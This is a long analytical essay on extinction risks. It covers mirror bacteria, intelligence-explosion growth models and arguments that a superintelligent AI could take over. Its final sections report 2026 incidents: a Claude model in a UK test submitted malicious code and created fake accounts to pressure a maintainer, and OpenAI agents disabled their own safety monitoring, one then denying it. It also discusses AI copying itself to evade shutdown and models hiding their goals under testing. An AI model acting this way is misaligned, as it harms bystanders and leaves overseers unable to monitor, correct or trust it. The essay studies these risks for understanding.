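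The worst documented case is a fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Scheele and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked it to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct. Lambert and colleagues (2020) replied that the data were too poor to establish which species the fungus had harmed, or how many. Its biology still suits it to causing extinctions, because it infects many species, some of which carry it without dying, and its spores can swim through water to the next host. Many of the frog species it threatens live in only a few mountain streams.

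Australia's rabbits show what can happen without those conditions. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus there to control them, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because a rabbit that took longer to die had more time to pass the virus on. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and Australia still has a great many of them.

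### Why people are harder to wipe out

Humans resemble the rabbits more than the island rats, because there are 8.2 billion of us, spread across every continent. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent would leave about 820,000 people. Unlike frogs, people can also respond deliberately. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa quarantined arriving ships, and nobody there died of the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its population.

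*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American research institute RAND, examines whether a hostile AI system could kill every human using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. The team began with the hypothesis that it could not, because people are too numerous, scattered and adaptable. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

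The RAND team found pathogens a plausible extinction threat. They thought someone could probably design an attack that would spread around the world quickly and kill nearly everyone it reached. But a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species, and communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so the attacker would have to find those communities and kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team "were not able to determine" whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. They did not think extinction plausible in any of their scenarios unless someone deliberately aimed for it.

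A pathogen that spreads only from person to person is unlikely to kill everyone, although it might be quite capable of killing billions. If someone has to hunt down the survivors, the epidemic is no longer a self-propagating process at the stage that matters most.

An organism that could live in soil, water and animals without needing people would be a better candidate. Writers call this danger "green goo", by analogy with grey goo. Since the end of 2024, most of the discussion has been about one hypothetical kind, mirror bacteria.

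### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other and, like left and right gloves, cannot be rotated to match. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. The two forms behave identically except when they interact with something else that is handed. One form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway because the receptors in the nose are also handed.

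Living things almost entirely use only one of the two mirror-image forms of each of their main molecules. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. Nobody knows why life uses this arrangement rather than the reverse. A mirror organism, with all of these molecules reversed, would in principle work just as well, because its enzymes would fit its own food and DNA exactly as ours fit ours.

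No mirror organism is known, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) why evolution could not produce one from existing life. Evolution proceeds in small steps, and a cell can't reverse its molecules a few at a time by mutation and still function. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders therefore has no counterpart for mirror life, because evolution has never produced mirror organisms whose effects we could observe.

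Mirror organisms might have arisen separately at the origin of life. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* reports a consensus that none exist on Earth today, but notes that nobody knows for sure. Finding some would be reassuring in one respect, because they would have been living alongside us without causing a catastrophe.

### From sandbox to threat

Louis Pasteur suggested in 1860 that a mirror-image living world might be possible. For most of the time since, people who thought about mirror life found it attractive. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and Ed Regis were enthusiastic about it in their book *Regenesis*. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a 2026 policy paper, they proposed using mirror organisms as a contained sandbox for experiments, because the organisms would not interact with other life. Viruses could not infect an industrial culture of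 mirror cells, and nothing would degrade it.

The later warning rests on much the same fact, since natural viruses that can't infect a mirror cell in a factory can't infect one in a river either. Two chemists had raised the matter in a letter to *Science* in 1992, but no thorough study followed for three decades.

That study came from 38 scientists, including Church, two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. One of these, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, told *Scientific American* in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror cell was no longer science fiction. In December 2024 the group published its warning in *Science* and released a 299-page technical report with it. Most of the 38 said they had begun as sceptics.

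### The argument for danger

To grow outside the laboratory, a mirror bacterium would first need food it could use. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients are achiral, meaning identical to their mirror images, and some common bacteria can grow on these alone. Adamala and colleagues think natural environments, including the bodies of animals, contain enough achiral nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow.

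A mirror cell would then have to avoid being killed, and its handedness would help. The viruses that attack bacteria bind to molecules on the cell's surface and take over its machinery, and neither step would work on a mirror cell. Single-celled predators might fail to recognise or digest it. Most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce would probably miss their targets.

Animals would be constantly exposed to these bacteria. Bacteria regularly leak through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them, but it must first detect them. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 review of mirror bacteria, explains that the immune system's first sensors recognise particular molecules on microbes, and that virtually all of these molecules are handed. The slower part of the immune system, which learns to make antibodies against a new invader, normally cuts the invader's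 proteins into fragments and displays these to other immune cells. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and another of the 38, compares the result to an inherited immune deficiency. Children with certain defects in their immune sensors die young despite antibiotics, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Relman thinks everyone would have several such deficiencies at once against mirror bacteria. The bacteria could kill without any special adaptation to humans, simply by multiplying unchecked, and the same might be true in other animals and in plants.

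Adamala and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". Like the amphibian fungus, such an organism would have a wide range of hosts and be able to persist outside any one of them.

They don't predict that every human would die, and their discussion of defences gives a reason to doubt it. They consider mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror viruses, and judge these very unlikely to be enough because nobody could deploy them across the whole living world. But they allow that countermeasures might give "some limited or localized protection". Civilization would still suffer terribly, but localized protection would prevent extinction if it covered a few thousand people and their food supply, and if those people could keep it up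 indefinitely. Nobody has worked out whether they could.

### Could mirror cells compete?

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject in Washington, at the request of a charity that several of the 38 had helped to set up. The published proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list many basic questions that participants could not answer, including whether mirror organisms would survive in natural environments at all.

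The argument depends on whether mirror bacteria would gain more from escaping predators and viruses than they would lose from a poorer diet. Suppose that ordinary soil bacteria divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, so their numbers hold steady, and that predators and viruses cause 80 per cent of the deaths. A mirror version that escaped both would die at a fifth of the ordinary rate. If its poor diet let it divide only half as often as ordinary bacteria, its reproduction number would be 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and it would spread. If it divided a tenth as often, the number would be 0.5 and it would die out. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

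*Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from May 2026, uses mathematical models to study the problem. The models divide nutrients into natural-handed, mirror-handed and achiral ones, and simulate mirror cells competing with natural cells for them. Some versions add a predator that eats only the natural cells, and another places the mirror bacteria in living tissue with immune cells. Mirror cells are severely limited across a broad range of modeled conditions, because they rely on scarce food that established microbes also consume. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* interpreted this as evidence that natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild.

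Five of the 38 scientists soon responded in Agashe, Binder and colleagues' *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (2026). The 38 had already accepted in their original *Science* paper that mirror cells would be worse at finding food, so the dispute is over how much worse, and whether safety from predators would make up for it. A model can show which quantities matter, but its result depends on the values its designers choose. A mirror bacterium that was outcompeted in most soils but survived in a few places, or inside animals, could still expose people to infection repeatedly.

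For now the modelling is a good reason to be less confident that mirror bacteria would overrun the planet, but it seems a weaker reason to think that releasing one would be safe.

### Would the immune system really be blind?

Workshop participants also disagreed widely about the immune system. At least one study suggests that some antibodies bind more readily to right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror proteins. No one has tested this with a mirror cell, since none exists.

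Natural bacteria provide some evidence of how mammals' immune systems would respond to mirror bacteria. Nearly all bacteria have some right-handed amino acids in their cell walls, and a few kinds, including the one that causes anthrax, also have a capsule made of them. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine against the anthrax capsule that produced antibodies and helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. The review concludes that mammals are "not completely defenseless" against mirror bacteria. But they would probably lack the help of T cells, which normally strengthen and sustain an antibody response, and the remaining defenses would probably not be enough to rely on.

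Other defences might also work, because some of the body's antimicrobial molecules attack bacteria in ways that don't depend on handedness. *Microbial Primer* accepts this but notes that the body releases many of these molecules only after its sensors detect an infection, and those sensors may not detect mirror bacteria.

In a letter responding to the *Science* paper, Ratmir Derda and colleagues suggested that the immune system might recognise a mirror cell by its glycans, the complex sugars that coat cells, even if it missed everything else. Glycans are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA.

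Researchers could settle part of this without building anything dangerous. Workshop participants suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in organoids (small lab-grown tissues). These tests would show how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules, but not what happens when a living mirror cell multiplies inside a body. Learning that would require an experiment with living mirror cells, which everybody wants to avoid.

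### How far away is a mirror cell?

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image proteins and DNA, thinks the discussion is far ahead of the science. Zhu (2025) reports in the *Nature* comment *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* that the group spent nearly four years making a mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long, the longest anyone had reported. The group had been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, which builds proteins, and was still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, all in the right places. Nobody has yet assembled a self-replicating cell even from natural parts.

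The sharpest practical disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Zhu wants one because it could quickly produce mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response. At the Washington workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could lead to self-replication. Joel Schneider thought large technical hurdles might still remain between such a ribosome and a living cell. The participants spoke of a "slippery slope" but did not agree on how readily one step would lead to the next.

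Most published estimates put a mirror bacterium at least a decade away. Adamala and colleagues wrote that the capability was probably at least ten years off and would need large investments. Two of the 38 give a range of 10 to 30 years in *Mirror life* (Think Global Health). Church, the exception, told Harvard Magazine, "It's less than a year," and added that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from published work (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025). A year and a half later, nobody has reported a mirror organism.

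The estimate of 10 to 30 years depends on how much effort people put into creating mirror life, and with little funding it could take much longer. But some of the necessary knowledge will come from research on synthetic cells with natural chirality, which is going ahead for unrelated reasons and which the 38 scientists want to continue.

### Zhu's case against an early ban

Zhu agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger people or the environment, but objects to restricting basic research now to prevent something so distant. Zhu compares this to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. If remote possibilities justified a moratorium here, they would also justify one in much of chemistry, physics and computer science.

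Zhu proposes that governments decide what rules to adopt when someone first assembles a self-replicating cell of natural handedness from biological parts, rather than impose an early ban. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act, and they would know more by then. Mirror-image enzymes that break down mirror molecules might even be available as a defence.

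The two sides are closer than they appear in headlines. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on making individual mirror-image molecules, such as drugs. They want to ban research aimed at creating a mirror organism, as well as the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Zhu's laboratory could continue most of its work under those rules.

They differ on who has to prove what. The 38 scientists think nobody should make a mirror organism unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*, Adamala says that pursuing mirror life isn't worth the risk. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 MIT Technology Review feature, reports that the researchers raising the alarm describe more than one route to mirror life. This is a problem for Zhu's plan, because a single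 checkpoint helps only if every route passes through it. The checkpoint also has to leave enough time afterwards, which depends on how far research on mirror components has advanced by then.

An exchange at the Washington workshop shows why the usual weighing of risks against benefits works badly here. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, offered a list of questions for judging risky experiments, beginning with whether the work would clearly benefit humanity. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that this was not enough if the experiment could credibly end multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify such a risk. The difficulty is judging whether the risk is credible, which depends on the questions about food and immunity.

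### The response so far

Institutions have responded quickly to the possible danger of mirror life, which doesn't exist yet. The British government's science office held a roundtable in January 2025. That year the Institut Pasteur hosted a conference in Paris on the risks, and participants at a meeting in Manchester examined which precursor technologies might need rules. In a draft report in July, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life. Germany's biosafety committee recognised the potential risks, supported further discussion and defended research on mirror molecules for medicine.

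The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the subject in March 2026. But preventing mirror life is proving harder than the broad agreement against it suggests, as Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

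None of this is binding. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the Washington workshop, noted that nobody has the power to enforce the UNESCO committee's moratorium. Drawing on the debate over editing human genes, Charo also objected that a pause with no stated conditions for ending it is really a ban, so people may agree to a ban while thinking they have agreed to a pause.

Most recently, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, by MacKenzie and colleagues (2026), proposed detecting mirror life by adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring the light they give off. The light waves twist like a corkscrew, and the direction of the twist can reveal the handedness of the molecules around the probe. Researchers could develop the method on ordinary cells, without a mirror organism. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield,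 2026) reports that the team plans to start this way but has run no tests yet. A working detector would help people find an outbreak while it was still in one place, but it would do little against bacteria that had already spread through soil and rivers.

### A danger named in advance

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, people can't tell how harmful a technology will be before they invent it. Mirror life is a partial exception, because scientists who had wanted to create it assessed its dangers first and decided not to, at least ten years before they expected anyone to be able to.

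Society would lose little by holding back from mirror bacteria at this early stage. No company sells them, and no army has built a programme around them. They have few foreseeable uses, because chemists can make mirror drugs in other ways. A ban becomes much harder to agree on once a technology has customers and people whose careers depend on it.

Early warnings also have drawbacks. They tell everyone, including people who want to cause harm, which organism to think about. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* defends the decision to publish by arguing that it gives humanity time to change course, which seems right because making a mirror organism would still take so much work. An early warning may also be wrong. Charo recalled that the American intelligence agencies' worldwide threat assessment listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction in 2016, and that later assessments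 dropped it. Concern about mirror life could also fade if experiments show that the immune system can handle mirror cells or that the cells starve.

Mirror life is a more serious candidate than grey goo for the process that progress must eventually reach. Its basic machinery works, since ordinary bacteria run on the mirror image of it. But the argument that it would kill everyone still depends on a chain of plausible steps, several of which nobody has tested, and some people might survive the resulting catastrophe. Nobody would make a mirror bacterium by chance during other work; someone would have to spend years on it after being told what it might do.

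## An intelligence explosion

Hardly anyone wants to make a mirror bacterium, but several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build AI systems that can do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. If such a system improved AI, and the improved AI did better research, the cycle might continue without human effort.

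The mathematician I. J. Good described this cycle in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

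Good's premises imply that the machine could find a better design, but not how much better it would be. Suppose the first machine finds an improvement of 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, yet the endless series raises ability by only about 21 per cent in total. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore treats the subject as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more ability AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve AI.

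### A growth equation

The modern version of the argument borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in the 1990s to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = c · A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work. The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries mostly provide better tools, and negative if they mostly use up the easy ideas.

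As long as people do the research, L grows slowly. But if AI supplies the effort, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(φ+λ).

Each doubling of A now takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if φ + λ is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table compares three cases that start at the same growth rate, which would double A in a year if it stayed constant.

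| Doubling | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Second | 20 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Third | 29 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Fourth | 41 months | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| A after ten years | 20 times the start | 1,024 times the start | infinite after 35 months |

No real technology becomes infinite, so the last entry means that progress would keep accelerating until it met a limit the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of computer chips or the best performance any program could achieve.

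Below this threshold, AI would keep improving, though at a falling percentage rate, whereas an epidemic below its threshold dies out. In the left-hand column, AI still improves twentyfold in a decade. AI research could therefore produce very capable machines without an explosion, but later and with more warning.

### Estimating the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) asked whether the loop could run on better software alone. More efficient software would let existing chips run more AI researchers, so L would rise with A.

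Eth and Davidson used r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. In terms of the equation, r = λ/(1 − φ) when φ is below 1, and r exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does. They concluded that r could well be high enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

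The threshold lies well inside that range. Estimates for older kinds of software also fall on both sides of it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but above 1 for several other fields, including computer vision. Humans did the research behind all of these programs, so the figures may not apply to an automated laboratory.

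Even an r above 1 might produce a fairly mild explosion. The geometric midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range is 1.2. At that value, if λ is 1, each doubling would take 11 per cent less time than the last, and after a thousandfold improvement the doublings would come only about three times as fast as at the start. As researchers used up the available ideas, r would also fall, so the acceleration could stop well before any physical limit.

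### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and their experiments need the same chips that everyone else in the laboratory is competing for. An automated laboratory might have a million researchers that can work without rest but still have to wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Suppose effective research effort is the harmonic mean of computing power K and labour L, 2/(1/K + 1/L), with both starting at 1. If computing power stays fixed, ten times the labour raises effort by a factor of 1.8, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Once AI labour is plentiful, effort hardly grows, so the loop slows down unless φ alone is at least 1. If effort is instead ((√K + √L)/2)², ten times the labour gives 4.3 times the effort, and a thousand times the labour gives about 270 times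 the effort.

Economists describe the difference by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the first example and 2 in the second. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would be high enough to allow an explosion. They then took into account that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so a given stock of chips can run fewer of them each year. This lowered the estimate to about zero, meaning that labour can't replace computing power at all.

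The data cover too few companies and years to show which model is right. Davidson has argued for the one that predicts faster progress. His reason is that laboratories' largest training runs grew faster than their total computing power, which left room for fewer full-scale experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

A related worry is that some new methods help only in very large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, invents an example in which a technique improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small training run and 4 times in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. If so, growth in computing power has made algorithms improve faster, and their progress would slow without it. Davidson accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, too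 short a time for scale to change much. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to the idea that AI's general intelligence would grow faster and faster until it was far beyond ours. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and finds that its defenders have mostly offered loose analogies. He also argues against it on the grounds that good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out.

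His best-known evidence on the first point comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

However, the growth equation already accounts for this, and the chip figures suggest returns well above the threshold. Over those roughly four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r is about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but if chips had been able to do the research, their numbers would have grown far faster than the difficulty did. Chip-making also depends on factories and years of physical testing, the slow steps Thorstad has in mind, so these figures don't show that it could explode by itself.

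Thorstad's objection about intelligence itself is harder to answer. The number of transistors has grown exponentially, but performance at chess, Go and weather forecasting has risen by roughly the same amount each time computing power was multiplied by a given factor. So a thousandfold gain in efficiency might add only a little intelligence. Defenders can reply that the loop needs research labour rather than intelligence as such, so modest gains in cleverness are enough if a slightly cleverer system can do twice as much useful research. Whether it can is an empirical question, and there was hardly any evidence about it when Thorstad was writing.

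### What AI can do by late 2026

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks each new model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been around an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours on their new set of harder tasks. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks.

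A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 of the tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

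The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The horizon extrapolated from METR's chart was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has also found weaknesses on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But it rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such work, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

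The companies report a similar mixture. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but they failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

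Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more to the recent growth in capabilities than anything else. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had supposed. This supports the case for a software explosion, since ideas seem to matter more than larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and finding better algorithms still requires running experiments.

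### Speeding up research is not yet an explosion

An intelligence explosion can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, even after people stop adding chips and researchers. Speeding up research is not enough, because a tool can double the pace of research without making it accelerate further. Calculators sped up engineering, and engineers used them to design better calculators, but this did not lead to runaway progress.

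Fermi's pile behaved similarly before it reached critical size. If someone put a neutron source inside, the uranium multiplied the neutrons several times over, but the reaction faded when the source was removed. At present, human researchers and a growing supply of chips play the role of the neutron source, and AI multiplies what they do.

The best evidence on the size of that multiplication comes from METR's staff, who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is substantially speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed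 that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Across all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, to keep information from competitors, blacked out the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also stressed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Commenting on the METR findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it started training models to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused OpenAI's speedup. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later. If each company has sped up once, the industry as a whole has not sped up twice. This rival explanation fits the public scores well,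 but it fits less well with the private evidence that led METR's staff to credit AI with most of Anthropic's speedup. A one-off boost would leave Anthropic at its new pace, while a strengthening loop would push it higher.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. He divides the loop into three links:

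- Better AI supplies more research labour. This link now looks much stronger than Davidson had expected.
- More labour produces more effective research, even with the same computing power. A twofold speed-up counts against the most severe bottlenecks, but milder ones could still appear later.
- More effective research produces better AI. This link looks slightly stronger than before.

The middle link deserves even more caution than Davidson gives it. If AI caused 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, it sped up progress about 1.7 times. In the harmonic-mean example, where unlimited labour can only double the effort, a sixfold increase in labour would produce that speed-up. It isn't absurd to think AI has increased labour that much, so Anthropic could be approaching a severe bottleneck and still show the results that METR found.

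Others are much more pessimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Davidson is unsure whether an explosion will happen, but says that automating AI research would make progress two or three times as fast even without one, and doubts that society could handle that.

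The evidence so far shows quite convincingly that AI can speed up research. Plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for a loop that keeps itself going, and nobody has observed such a loop directly. Nobody can until AI does nearly all the research, because the last tasks that need people will hold back the rest. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could be at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly.

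### Programs that copy themselves

An AI system could also spread more simply, by copying itself. A program needs only another computer to run on, not a factory. For a system that had escaped its owners, the reproduction number would be the average number of working copies each copy set up before someone shut it down.

An AI system would need computing power to spread. The most capable models need expensive chips, most of which sit in data centres whose owners notice unexplained use. This should help keep R low for as long as people control the chips. A smaller model could hide in more places but would be less able to defend itself. Copying alone only produces more of the same system, as with a computer worm. The system becomes much more dangerous if its copies can also earn money, improve themselves or persuade people to protect them.

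### From superintelligence to extinction

The growth equation does not show that an intelligence explosion would lead to extinction. The resulting AI would cause extinction only if its goals conflicted with human survival and it had enough power to act on them. Good's remark about docility concerned this step from explosion to extinction, but he said little about how to ensure docility.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), makes the most forceful case that the second step would follow. It begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the finished system is trying to do.

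Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to differ from the intended ones, and compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, and a taste for sweet, energy-rich food helped them survive and reproduce. With better technology, people invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, and their behaviour no longer matched what evolution had selected for. Similarly, an AI might behave well throughout training and then pursue something else once it had the power to.

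A superintelligence would have reasons to remove humans even if its goals involved no hatred of them. Almost any large project goes better with more energy and materials, and humans use both. Humans might also switch the AI off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would succeed by means we can't foresee, much as a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting the moves. If it did, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake and try again.

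The comparison with evolution is a weak point. Nobody guided evolution, inspected the motives it was producing in people or corrected them along the way. AI developers choose the training material, test the result in thousands of situations and train it again when it misbehaves. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written about long-term risks, made this objection in a 2025 review of the book. He also argued that an AI whose goals were somewhat wrong needn't want to take over, and might prefer a safe bargain to a risky rebellion.

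Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that tests reveal behaviour rather than goals, and that a system clever enough to recognise a test could pass it for its own reasons. This seems right, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that the AI would almost certainly be deadly. It shows only that developers couldn't be sure it was safe.

Another dispute is whether a victorious AI would bother to kill everyone. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that spread through the solar system could spare the planet and give up very little sunlight. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a slight concern for existing people might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that billionaires don't hand $77 to whoever asks, though it is about the same fraction of a great fortune. This reply is convincing if the AI has no concern for people, but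 less so if it has a little, which AI systems might well pick up from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from.

An AI would also need the power to exterminate humanity. The RAND team that examined pathogens also listed four requirements: the AI would have to have that aim, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help it or hide its intentions from them, and keep running without human maintenance. The last is hard to meet at present because AI depends on chip factories and power stations that people run, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. But it could wait until robots were able to do that work, and an explosion in research might shorten the wait considerably.

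The speed of the first step therefore affects the second. If the doublings take a year or more, developers will probably see smaller failures first and have time to learn from them, and no single system is likely to get far ahead of the others. If they take days, the first serious failure may come from a system that nobody can stop.

### Incidents in 2026

Several incidents bear on whether training gives AI systems the goals developers intend. In one, during a July 2026 test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access and with some safeguards turned off, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a genuine software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario but told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The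 model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it.

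These cases support one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fairly well. A model can correctly answer what is harmful and still do the harmful thing, so its answers are a poor guide to its behaviour. But the systems seem to have used unacceptable means to pursue tasks people had given them, and nothing suggests that they wanted to escape or hurt anyone. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

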